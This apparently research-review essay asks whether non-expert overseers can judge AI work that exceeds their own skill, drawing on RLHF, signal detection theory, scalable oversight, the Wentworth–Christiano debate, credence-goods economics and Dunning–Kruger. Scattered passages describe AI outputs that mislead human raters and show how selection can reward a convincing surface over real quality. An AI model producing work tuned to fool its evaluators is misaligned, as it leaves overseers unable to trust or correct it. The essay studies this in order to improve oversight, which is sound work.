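# Can non-expert overseers recognize when an AI system outperforms them?

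## What it means to recognize a better performance, and how this is measured

Companies that build AI systems rely on overseers, the people whose judgments help to train, approve or correct those systems. On many tasks the system now does better work than the overseer could, which raises the question of how well people can tell which of two performances is better when both exceed their own. Some overseers are non-experts, who have no training in the field and could not produce work of the quality they judge. Others are adjacent experts, who trained in a related field or reached a lower level in the same one. The evidence comes partly from research on AI and partly from older settings, such as music competitions, wine tastings and judged sports, where people have long ranked performances they could not have given themselves.

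*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from its public website, where users vote on code by two anonymous AI models. A user asked for a gallery web page that adapts to the screen. Both models returned code that looked reasonable, and a user would have struggled to pick the better one by reading it. When the code ran, one page showed a working, attractive grid of pictures and the other fell short. Someone who cannot program could vote sensibly after seeing the pages, but would be guessing from the code alone.

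Developers turn such votes into a training signal through human-preference training, usually in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure with video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and marked which clip they preferred, or that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. A second model, the reward model, learned to give every clip a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 came out as

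P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The researchers fitted the scores to the recorded choices, and the system then practised whatever earned a high score. People had to look at less than 1% of the system's activity, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks that people can recognize as well done but cannot necessarily demonstrate, so their method depends on raters recognizing good performance. They allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random mistakes average out over many comparisons, but when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns to reward what they wrongly preferred, and training pushes the system towards it.

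### Four abilities

"Recognizing a better performance" covers four abilities that people often confuse. Ranking means telling which of two performances is better when the judge could have produced neither, as when a voter compares two web pages they couldn't have built. Noticing a superior means realizing that someone else's performance beats one's own, which also requires judging one's own work fairly. Grading means calling a single output right or wrong without another to compare it with. Much everyday oversight takes this form, because an assistant usually returns one answer. The last ability is knowing when one cannot tell, and then abstaining or asking for help instead of presenting a guess as a verdict.

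The same people can have one of these abilities and lack another. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that a function's result must meet. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with one assertion. The errors were subtle. One incorrect assertion, for example, looked plausible and failed only when a list contained the same number twice. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance, yet their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They nevertheless rated the correct assertions as more complete than the incorrect ones, and their completeness ratings rose slightly with an independent measure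 of how many bugs each assertion would catch (a correlation of 0.18). This correlation is weak, and the evidence about ranking is indirect because the programmers never saw two assertions side by side. Still, it suggests that people who could not find the errors had some sense of which work was stronger.

Non-programmers have less to base their judgment on. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI-written data analyses, explained in plain language. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best critics earned a bonus. Even so, the participants caught no flaw consistently, and each missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. They spotted explicit errors more often than omissions. For instance, nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to a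 sales forecast.

Some of the misses had little to do with technical knowledge. When the task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed the flaw. In a second survey, Virk and Liu listed the AI's steps separately, and eight of nine participants noticed it. The groups are tiny, but the result shows that presentation can hide a fault from people who could understand it.

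Omissions are particularly hard to grade because the judge has to know what a better answer would include. In a side-by-side comparison, the other output may show what is missing. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, expects people to be able to compare outputs even when they can no longer score them, and cites the developers of the Llama 2 model, who reported that annotators gave useful comparisons of writing beyond their own ability. But Huyen also points out that a user who asks a mathematics question because they do not know the answer has no basis for choosing between two different answers.

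### Inspection and outcome

A voter who reads the code judges by inspection, examining the work itself, while one who looks at the finished page judges by outcome. Huyen illustrates the distinction with chess, where it is hard to rate the strength of a single move, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. Likewise, someone who doesn't know an algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor can still run a program on 15 and 20 and check that it returns 5.

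Outcomes make the overseer's job much easier when they are available, but often they are not. An essay has no final score, and the outcome of a treatment plan or a bridge design may arrive years after someone had to approve it. Outcomes can also be incomplete. A program that works on three trials may fail on the fourth, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) points out that running code does not fully show how readable, efficient or easy to maintain it is. In its analysis of the BigCodeArena votes, the prevalence of near-ties was 41%, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general conversation, even though BigCodeArena voters could run the code they were judging.

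### What counts as the right answer

To score judges, a researcher needs a ground truth, a standard for deciding whether a judgment was correct. The simplest is an answer key, as on an exam. But keys can contain errors and ambiguities. Kaufman and colleagues had to discard three of their 29 functions because the public benchmark they came from was ambiguous. And for open-ended tasks, as Huyen notes, there are too many good responses for anyone to list.

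A measured result, such as running time or sales, doesn't require an answer key. But it captures only the part of quality that someone thought to measure, and other causes can affect it. For example, purchases on a shopping site may rise because the recommendations improved or because a promotion began the same week.

When a task has no answer key and performance can't be measured with an instrument, researchers often use a jury's verdict as the standard. In *When eyes outvote ears*, Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez (2026) counted a participant's choice among three violinists as correct if it matched the eventual winner of the competition. Strictly, this measures agreement with the jury. The jurors may themselves have responded to a surface cue, meaning a feature that is easy to perceive but at most loosely related to quality, such as stage manner, length, fluency or price. The clips also came from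 semi-finals, and the eventual winner may not have played best in them.

Experimenters can instead create the difference themselves, by planting an error or by pairing strong items with weak ones. Kaufman and colleagues did this by giving every function one correct and one incorrect assertion. This method provides the firmest ground truth, but the experimenter sets the difficulty. Wide gaps produce high scores, which are little evidence of whether the same judges could tell two excellent systems apart.

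When researchers have no ground truth, they tend to measure agreement instead. Reliability is the extent to which a judge repeats a verdict on the same item or agrees with other judges. Validity is the extent to which the verdicts match the ground truth. Low reliability limits validity, since a judge who reverses a right-or-wrong verdict on the same item must have been mistaken once. But high reliability does not guarantee validity. If every member of a panel always prefers the longer answer, they agree perfectly but may be unable to tell which answer is better.

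Real raters show a milder version of this. In the programming experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), raters' scores correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with the programs' actual correctness. We would expect such a gap if the raters relied on the same imperfect cues. Hiring more raters, or keeping only those who agree with the majority, would not close it.

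### Forced choice and d′

A high percentage of correct verdicts does not show that an overseer can tell good outputs from bad ones. An overseer who approves every output of a system that is right 95% of the time will be correct 95% of the time without detecting a single error. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard way to separate ability from a tendency to favor one verdict. In signal detection theory, each item gives the judge an impression of some strength, and the judge says "yes" when the impression passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Good items give stronger impressions on average, but the ranges for good and bad items overlap. The distance between the two averages, in units of standard deviation, is d′ (d-prime). A d′ of zero means that the judge cannot tell good items from bad ones.

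For yes-or-no grading, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of good items that the judge accepts and F is the share of bad items that the judge accepts. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so z(p) is the point on the bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and z(0.5) is 0. In an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, which gives 0.64 − 0.03, or a d′ of about 0.6. The programmers had some ability to tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but also a marked tendency to accept assertions.

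Separating ability from tendency matters for oversight because an overseer's results depend on both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same model to people who take advice from an AI. In that model, when the AI is more accurate than the person, being more willing to accept its advice improves the person's results, and the advantage grows with the person's skill at telling good advice from bad.

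A forced-choice test avoids the criterion. The judge sees two or three items and must pick the best, so a general readiness to say "yes" has nothing to act on. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, gives the formulas. With two options, the judge picks whichever item leaves the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the probability of a correct choice is p = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Turned round, this is

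d′ = √2·z(p).

Vogt and colleagues summarize a music experiment by Mehr, Scannell and Winner in which listeners picked the better of two musicians 68.4% of the time. Since z(0.684) is about 0.48, d′ is 1.414 × 0.48, or about 0.68.

With three options, guessing yields 33.3% instead of 50%. The best item now has to beat two rivals, and the probability of a correct choice becomes

p = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)² dx,

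where φ is the normal density and Φ(x)² is the chance that both weaker items leave an impression below x. No simple formula inverts this, so researchers use software or tables. A score of 50% therefore means different things in the two tests. With two options it is what a coin would achieve. With three it is half as many again as guessing would produce: Vogt and colleagues report 50.5% correct in one three-option condition and a d′ of 0.572. The same d′ would give about 66% with two options, so these participants did almost as well as the listeners who scored 68.4%, despite a raw score 18 points lower.

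Whether a score is reliably above chance also depends on how many choices participants make. In that condition of Vogt and colleagues' study, participants made 208 choices and got 105 right, whereas guessing would have gotten about 69 right. Five right out of ten would be weak evidence, because someone guessing among three options does at least that well about one time in five.

The formulas assume that impressions follow bell curves of equal width and that judges do not favour the first or last item they see. Forced choice also discards information that an overseer needs, because judges must pick a winner even when both outputs are bad and cannot answer "I cannot tell". A d′ from such a test measures how well a judge ranks outputs, so a judge with a decent d′ may still approve a wrong answer shown alone.

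### The oversight question

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, frames the problem in a way that fits these measures. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes a model that produces text, code or actions, and human raters whose preferences help to align it. In this setup, the model knows more about the task than the raters do. The quality of its outputs is still "in-theory knowable", for example because their consequences will turn out clearly good or bad, even if nobody can discern it at the time. AISI asks how raters with these limits can be used to get outputs that are actually good. This problem and the methods meant to solve it are called scalable oversight. Most of these methods try to break a judgment that people cannot make into easier ones that they can.

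In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal partly from AISI staff, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones and what human feedback measures. The second question is about validity, and it can be answered only if some ground truth exists, so the assumption that quality is knowable matters a great deal. It lets researchers test overseers today on problems whose answers someone else already knows. In sandwiching, for example, non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are, and experts score the result. Such tests can differ from real oversight in how often errors occur, and this difference is hard to remove. Half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues prepared were wrong, whereas AISI expects that people who audit AI systems may face work that is nearly all fine, in which the rare failure is easy to miss.

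## Theoretical arguments about whether judging is easier than doing

People can oversee a system that outperforms them only if judging work takes less skill than doing it. Everyday experience suggests it often does. Most people can tell whether a pepper grinder works, but few could make one. Researchers disagree about how far this extends to complicated work, where a judge may not know what to look for.

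### Problems whose solutions are quick to check

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that judging is easier than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. As the numbers grow, the search soon becomes impractical while the multiplication stays quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can solve the problem again. Almost all specialists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that checking is sometimes fundamentally easier than solving, but nobody has proved this.

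Some answers have no quick check of this kind. Suppose an expert says that a large puzzle has exactly 4,112 solutions. Even a complete list would not show that there are no others. Interactive proofs can help in such cases. The checker asks questions, chosen partly at random, that only someone who knows the truth could keep answering correctly.

A common illustration involves a color-blind judge and two balls, identical except that one is red and the other green. An expert says that the colors differ. The judge hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the expert would be guessing, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, even without being able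 to see the difference.

This result is encouraging for oversight, but it depends on someone having reduced the dispute to one exact question. The judge also learns only that the expert can tell the balls apart, not whether the difference matters. Debate between AI systems, a proposed oversight method, draws on the same theory.

In a language such as Lean, every step of a formal proof has to follow fixed rules, so a small program can check a proof that no person could follow, including the long ones that AI systems now write. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that other fields will copy mathematicians, who check AI-written proofs in Lean, and programmers, who run tests on AI-written code. A tax return might come with a check against each rule, and a legal memo with a check of its citations. Cunningham advises people to ask an AI for a way to verify its answer along with the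 answer.

Cunningham also lists what is easy and what is hard to verify, and some items on one list closely resemble items on the other. It is easy to verify that a formalized proof is sound, but hard to verify a proof written for human readers. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four color theorem for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. It is also easy to verify that code passes a particular test, but hard to verify that it meets its full specification. In the easy cases, someone has already turned the requirement into something a machine can test, and that step also needs human judgment. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms, but a person still has to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they meant.

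### Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks this step is usually the hard part. He and Paul Christiano, who led the paper on human-preference training described earlier, began discussing the question in 2022 in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a post about using AI to do alignment research. Wentworth objected that if developers select for proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize for the measure.

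Wentworth supported the objection with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, vastly more would convince a reviewer than would convince a reviewer and also be correct, because correctness is an additional and very demanding condition. A search that stops at the first convincing document will therefore probably stop at an incorrect one.

Christiano replied that the argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to proposals written by people and to any reviewer who wasn't almost perfect. He thought that reviewers' skill must matter more than that. He agreed that fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But when the evaluation is long and informed critics point out holes, he expected that good work would soon become the easier way to look good, at least for some kinds of work. Wentworth answered that people can draw on more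 than the finished document, because authors know how they arrived at their own proposals, while an AI might reason in a way that has little to do with the explanation it gives.

Christiano argues from experience in research and development, where checking seems much easier than producing in almost every field. It is easier to recognize a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to test a quantum computer than to build one. Verifying software is also easier than writing it, if the checker can use the program, get clear explanations and ask for good tests.

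These examples are persuasive, but they describe favorable conditions. The checker can usually test the product, repeat the experiment or question the maker, so much of the checking relies on outcomes. The checker also often has related expertise. Christiano, for instance, claims that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognize important new ideas in the field without being able to generate them. This leaves open how well someone outside the field would do.

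*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) extended the argument to ordinary purchases. Wentworth expects that thorough research into almost any household object, from keyboards to refrigerators, would reveal faults that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these faults because they don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to correct them. In one of Wentworth's examples, a chair and screen hold the sitter's neck at an awkward angle. The sitter adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck hours later and may never connect the pain to the chair and screen.

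In other cases, the buyer can't state what they want. To verify that a refrigerator is the best one for them, buyers would have to spell out their long-term values, which nobody knows how to do. Software buyers face a similar problem when they want to know that a large block of code from a contractor does the right thing and has no security holes. A verification tool can check the code against a formal specification, but Wentworth estimates that writing the specification takes at least as much work as writing the code. Outcomes don't always show whose work was bad, either. If a hundred workers each build one part of a product and the product fails, the worker who made one small connector may never learn whether that part was at fault.

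One commenter argued that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the complexity-theory sense, because nobody has defined it as a computation. This seems right, and it limits how far P and NP apply to oversight, since more computing power does not help a judge who has no test to run.

Other commenters thought Wentworth had confused "easier" with "easy". Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing, and a buyer who overlooks a fault in a refrigerator would be unlikely to do better by designing one from scratch. Someone familiar with Christiano's views added that he does not think checking is generally easy, and that he thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job. Christiano did not reply to the post, so the post is better evidence of Wentworth's position than of Christiano's.

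Both of them could be right. Checking may be much easier than producing and still be too hard for the overseer. Wentworth also argued in the comments that a single property can make delegation unsafe, if people's survival depends on it and nobody can check it. But the household examples mostly concern grading rather than ranking. A buyer who would never have noticed the problem with the neck might still choose the better of two chairs, if chairs with good backrests and sturdy legs also tend to have the right height. Whether ranking works depends on how closely the visible qualities correlate with the hidden ones.

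The answer probably also differs within a single field. The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* expresses the most optimism about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. It proposes automating that kind first and using the results to help with conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate.

### A novice facing two experts

A judge who cannot assess the work may still be able to assess whoever produced it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes these two approaches to conflicting expert testimony, and describes assessing the testimony itself as extremely unpromising because training gives the experts such an advantage. Philosophers have therefore concentrated on assessing the experts. This problem goes back to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

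In *Experts*, the standard modern treatment, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other can be justified in trusting one more than the other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or does not trust them enough to use them. Goldman examines five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

The experts' arguments are the most direct kind of evidence, but many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the relevant expertise can tell whether they are true. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, even without being able to check the rebuttals. Goldman calls this indirect justification, because the novice reasons from the performance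 to the expertise and from the expertise to the conclusion. Its weakness is that quick, smooth answers may come from debating skill or coaching rather than mastery of the subject.

The novice can also count how many other experts take each side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when this helps. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Their agreement should shift the novice's odds on H by the factor

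[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

The first bracket is the evidence from X, and the second is what Y adds. Suppose that X is right 80% of the time whether or not H is true, and that the novice starts at even odds. X's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the novice's confidence in H to 80%. If Y is just as good and reached the belief independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the second bracket equals 1 and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many such disciples agree. The same is true of a disciple who follows X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true.

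Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof needs an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail in practice when people choose carefully whom to follow, because the size of an expert's following is then some evidence of the expert's quality, even if the followers never think about the particular claim. A novice would still need to know how the followers chose.

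Credentials and ratings come from other experts, so relying on them raises the same difficulty. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and beliefs it considers fundamental.

Evidence of experts' interests and biases is often easier for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both experts may have something to gain, and a bias that a whole field shares is very hard for an outsider to detect.

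Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice cannot now verify a prediction that an eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that an air conditioner works again after a repair. If someone keeps giving answers that novices can later confirm, and there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses to be likely, novices can infer that the person has expertise without acquiring any themselves. Experts with proven records can then vouch for others. However, track records are not always available. A juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up how often each witness has been right.

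An AI system's track record covers only questions whose answers eventually became clear. The system could do well on those and badly on questions that never get a clear answer. An overseer who trusts the system on the latter because of its track record is assuming that both kinds of question require the same ability.

*Why and how to assess expertise*, a practical guide for people who hire or fund experts, suggests looking at how someone learned, including how they process information, which sources they use, what feedback they get and how long they have practiced. The guide presents these as necessary conditions for expertise, so they can rule a candidate out but not confirm that they are an expert. Its author withheld a second method because it would be easier to game if it became widely known. Any public sign of quality has this weakness once the people or systems being judged have a reason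 to imitate it.

### Services that buyers cannot judge even after use

Economists have studied markets in which sellers know more than buyers about what the buyers need. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes goods by when buyers discover their quality. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying. They learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. With credence goods, such as medical treatment and car repairs, buyers do not know which quality they need and often cannot tell afterwards whether they got it.

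Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, credit Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding the category of credence goods in 1973, and describe three ways a seller can exploit the buyer. In undertreatment, the seller provides less than the buyer needs. In overtreatment, the seller replaces an engine that needed only an adjustment. In overcharging, the seller makes the adjustment but bills for a new engine. The buyer can see whether the car runs, and so can detect undertreatment at least some of the time. But if the car runs, the buyer cannot tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

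Field evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of customers who can't judge what they need. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In another experiment, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary. Customers who can judge better seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

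Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, under certain conditions, prices alone can remove a seller's incentive to cheat ignorant buyers. Buyers must have similar needs and must stay with the seller who made the diagnosis. Either the seller must also be liable for undertreatment, or the buyer must be able to verify which service the seller performed. Suppose a minor repair costs a mechanic $20 and a major one $60. If the mechanic charges $50 and $120, the profit is $30 on the minor repair and $60 on the major one, which gives the mechanic a reason to recommend the major one. If the mechanic charges $50 and $90, the profit is $30 either way. A customer who can verify the service and sees equal margins can trust the diagnosis without understanding engines.

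Laboratory markets often do not work this way. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports that verifiability alone often does not sustain trade among people, and finds the same in simulated markets where AI agents are both buyers and sellers. No AI buyer approached an AI seller, whatever objective the researchers gave the sellers, even when equal margins removed the reason to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) adds that human participants struggle with the strategy of these markets but can still reach moderate cooperation, because some care about fairness or about the other side.

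The comparison with AI oversight is useful but imperfect. A summary that leaves out an important finding resembles undertreatment, and an overseer who knows only that the summary reads well is like the driver who knows only that the car starts. However, the economic models assume a seller who knows what the buyer needs and cheats for profit. An AI system may fall short without knowing what the user needs, and in that case better incentives would not be enough.

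### A judge who relies on surface cues

Most judges have some information about quality but also respond to cues that matter less. Cunningham sketches a model in which a reader cares about quality q but sees only a signal s = q + p, where p is polish. The signal is reliable as long as better authors also produce more polished work. When AI makes polish easy to produce, everyone's work has it, and the signal becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

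A slightly fuller model gives numbers. Suppose that quality across a system's outputs follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge gives every output a score, which we can put on the same scale, and the scores correlate with quality at ρ. The judge then sees two outputs picked at random and prefers the one with the higher score. The preference is correct when the difference in score has the same sign as the difference in quality. The two differences also correlate at ρ, and for normal distributions the probability that they have the same sign is

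P(correct) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

with the arcsine in radians. A judge with ρ = 0 gets 50%, and one with ρ = 1 gets 100%. In between, accuracy rises slowly. It is about 60% at ρ = 0.3, 67% at ρ = 0.5 and still only 80% at ρ = 0.8.

When polish becomes easier to produce, the share of pairs a judge ranks correctly can fall even if the judge hasn't changed. A reader who judges by polish alone ranks 67% of pairs correctly if polish correlates with quality at 0.5, but 53% if AI tools weaken the correlation to 0.1.

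Accuracy also depends on the gap in quality between the two outputs. If they differ by Δ standard deviations, the judge picks the better one with probability Φ(ρΔ/√(2(1 − ρ²))), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. For ρ = 0.5, that probability is 79% when the outputs are two standard deviations apart and 53% when they are 0.2 apart.

### What selection does

Overseers often use judgments to select. In the simplest case, a system produces n outputs and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Let m(n) be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The winning output has an average score of m(n). Since an output with score s has an average quality of ρs, the expected quality of the winner is

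ρ × m(n).

With ρ = 0.3, the output the judge picks from 10 is 0.46 standard deviations above average, and the pick from 100 is 0.75 above. With ρ = 0.5, the pick from 10 is 0.77 above. Improving the judge from 0.3 to 0.5 therefore helps about as much as producing ten times as many outputs. A perfect judge's pick from 10 would be 1.54 above average.

So selection helps even when the judge is weak, as long as ρ is positive. But it also increases everything else the judge rewards, which can make the work seem to have improved more than it has. Suppose the judge's score gives a weight of 0.3 to quality and 0.6 to a surface cue, such as a confident tone, and the rest is random error that keeps the standard deviation of the scores at 1. If the cue is uncorrelated with quality, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is 0.75 standard deviations above average in quality and 1.50 above average in confidence.

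The outcome is worse if strengthening the cue lowers quality. For example, a system with a fixed length limit might sound more confident by leaving out the qualifications that make an answer accurate. If quality and the cue correlate at −r, the score correlates with quality at 0.3 − 0.6r and with the cue at 0.6 − 0.3r. The table compares three cases using the same weights.

| Relation between cue and quality | Correlation of score with quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Quality of best of 10 | Quality of best of 100 | Cue level of best of 100 |
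|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 0.30 | 60% | +0.46 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| Cue costs quality (r = 0.5) | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | +1.13 |
| Cue costs more quality (r = 0.7) | −0.12 | 46% | −0.18 | −0.30 | +0.98 |

In the last case, the judge still gives quality a positive weight and, without random error, would always choose the better of two outputs that sounded equally confident. Yet the judge's choices produce worse work than random choice would, and choosing from more outputs makes the work worse still. However steep the trade-off between quality and confidence, selection can do worse than chance only if the judge gives the confidence cue more weight than quality.

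The model clarifies the dispute between Wentworth and Christiano. If judges' scores correlate positively with quality among the outputs that a system can produce, delegation helps, and more effort on evaluation increases the benefit. If the correlation is negative, searching harder for convincing work does harm. A correlation measured on ordinary work doesn't settle the sign, because selection may favor unusual outputs in which the cue is strong but quality is low. The model ignores this possibility by keeping r fixed, so it may overstate the benefit of very strong selection. Training can also select more strongly than choosing among 100 existing outputs, since it changes what the system produces.

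### Pooling several judges

One remedy for weak individual judges is to take a majority vote among many of them. If eleven judges each pick the better of two outputs 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 such judges, it is right about 98% of the time.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single judge. If a misleading cue leaves each judge with only a 40% chance of being right about a particular pair, the majority of eleven judges is right about 25% of the time. Extra opinions also help only to the extent that they carry separate information, as Goldman's example of the disciples shows.

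How much pooling helps overall depends on whether the judges share a cue. The judge in the first row of the table ranks 60% of pairs correctly. If eleven such judges respond to different, unrelated cues, averaging their scores largely cancels out the cues, and the panel ranks about 76% of pairs correctly. If they all respond to the same cue, averaging cancels out only their random errors. The panel then ranks about 64% correctly, and adding more judges would never take it past 65%.

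When the shared cue reduces quality, as in the last row, pooling lowers accuracy from about 46% of pairs for a single judge to about 43% for the panel. Pooling cancels out random errors, which had partly offset the judges' consistent preference for the wrong output. An overseer who adds judges therefore gains most by choosing people who would be misled by different things, even if none of them is better than the existing judges.

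## Psychological experiments on recognizing skill above one's own

In the models above, each judge had a fixed ability to detect quality. In practice, this ability presumably depends on what the judge knows, and psychologists have tested this by having people with different levels of skill judge the same work. The best-known experiment used a grammar test, where judging an answer takes almost the same knowledge as giving one.

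### Students who graded their classmates

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, asked 84 Cornell University students to decide whether the underlined part of each of 20 sentences was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. The students then estimated their scores and their rank among their peers. Those in the bottom quarter averaged 9.2 correct answers but thought they had 12.9. Their scores put them at the 10th percentile, but they guessed the 61st. Students in the top quarter estimated their scores fairly accurately but placed themselves at the 70th percentile when they were at the 89th.

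Several weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back to grade five other students' tests. The five tests had the same average and spread as the whole group's, and the graders knew this. The correlation between each grader's grades and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom students. The top students' grades were off by about 1.8 questions per test, and the bottom students' by about 3.5.

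If we treat these correlations as ρ in the earlier formula for random pairs, the top students would rank about 73% of pairs correctly and the bottom students about 62%. The conversion is rough because each grader saw only five tests. Still, it seems the bottom students could, to some extent, rank work that was mostly better than their own.

The two groups faced different tasks, though, because the bottom students mostly graded tests that were better than their own and the top students mostly graded tests that were worse. We therefore don't know how well the top students would have judged someone who outperformed them. The difference between the groups was also barely statistically significant, with only 36 graders.

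After grading, the students reviewed their own tests and re-rated themselves. The top students raised their estimate of their own rank from the 70th percentile to the 80th, apparently because they had seen that their peers did worse than they had assumed. The bottom students went from the 61st to the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. After reading several tests better than their own, they still thought they had beaten most of the group.

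*The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes similar results in other settings. When medical students watched videos of other students conducting interviews, the best interviewers raised their self-ratings, which brought them closer to their supervisors' opinions. The worst interviewers did not change theirs. At a college debate tournament, the weakest quarter of debaters thought they were winning nearly 60% of their matches but won 22%. They heard their opponents' arguments in full, so they had plenty of opportunity to notice that the other side was better.

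### The double burden and the statistical objection

Kruger and Dunning attribute these results to what they call a double burden. People who don't know the rules of grammar make mistakes, and the same gaps in knowledge keep them from recognizing those mistakes or seeing that someone else's answer is better.

Critics reply that much of the pattern in the self-ratings could be a statistical artifact. When two measures are only loosely related, people with extreme values on one tend to be closer to average on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. A critic writing on Social Science Space describes a simulation in which 1,154 fictional people received random test scores and random self-ratings. In such a group, the bottom quarter of scorers average about the 12.5th percentile in rank and about 50 in self-rating, so they seem to overestimate themselves by 37.5 points.

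Most people also rate themselves above average. Suppose everyone's self-rating is random, but the average is the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter would then overestimate itself by an average of 52.5 percentile points, and the top quarter would underestimate itself by 22.5. In the grammar study, the figures were 51 and 19. Random self-ratings and a general tendency to overrate oneself could therefore produce roughly what Kruger and Dunning observed.

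Dunning offers several replies to the regression explanation. Neither correcting for the tests' unreliability nor offering students $100 for an exactly correct estimate of their score changed the results much. Weak students also overestimated the number of questions they got right, an estimate that does not require comparing themselves with anyone. Dunning adds that calling the finding "regression" only relabels it unless someone explains why self-ratings are so loosely related to performance.

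The last reply seems fair, but a loose relationship could mean that everyone is bad at judging themselves, not just the least skilled. In one of Kruger and Dunning's logic tests, the bottom and top quarters both thought they had answered about 14 of 20 questions correctly, but their actual averages were 9.6 and 16.9. Moore and Small (2007) also report that people believe they are above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones, which would make weak performers look overconfident on an easy task and realistic on a hard one.

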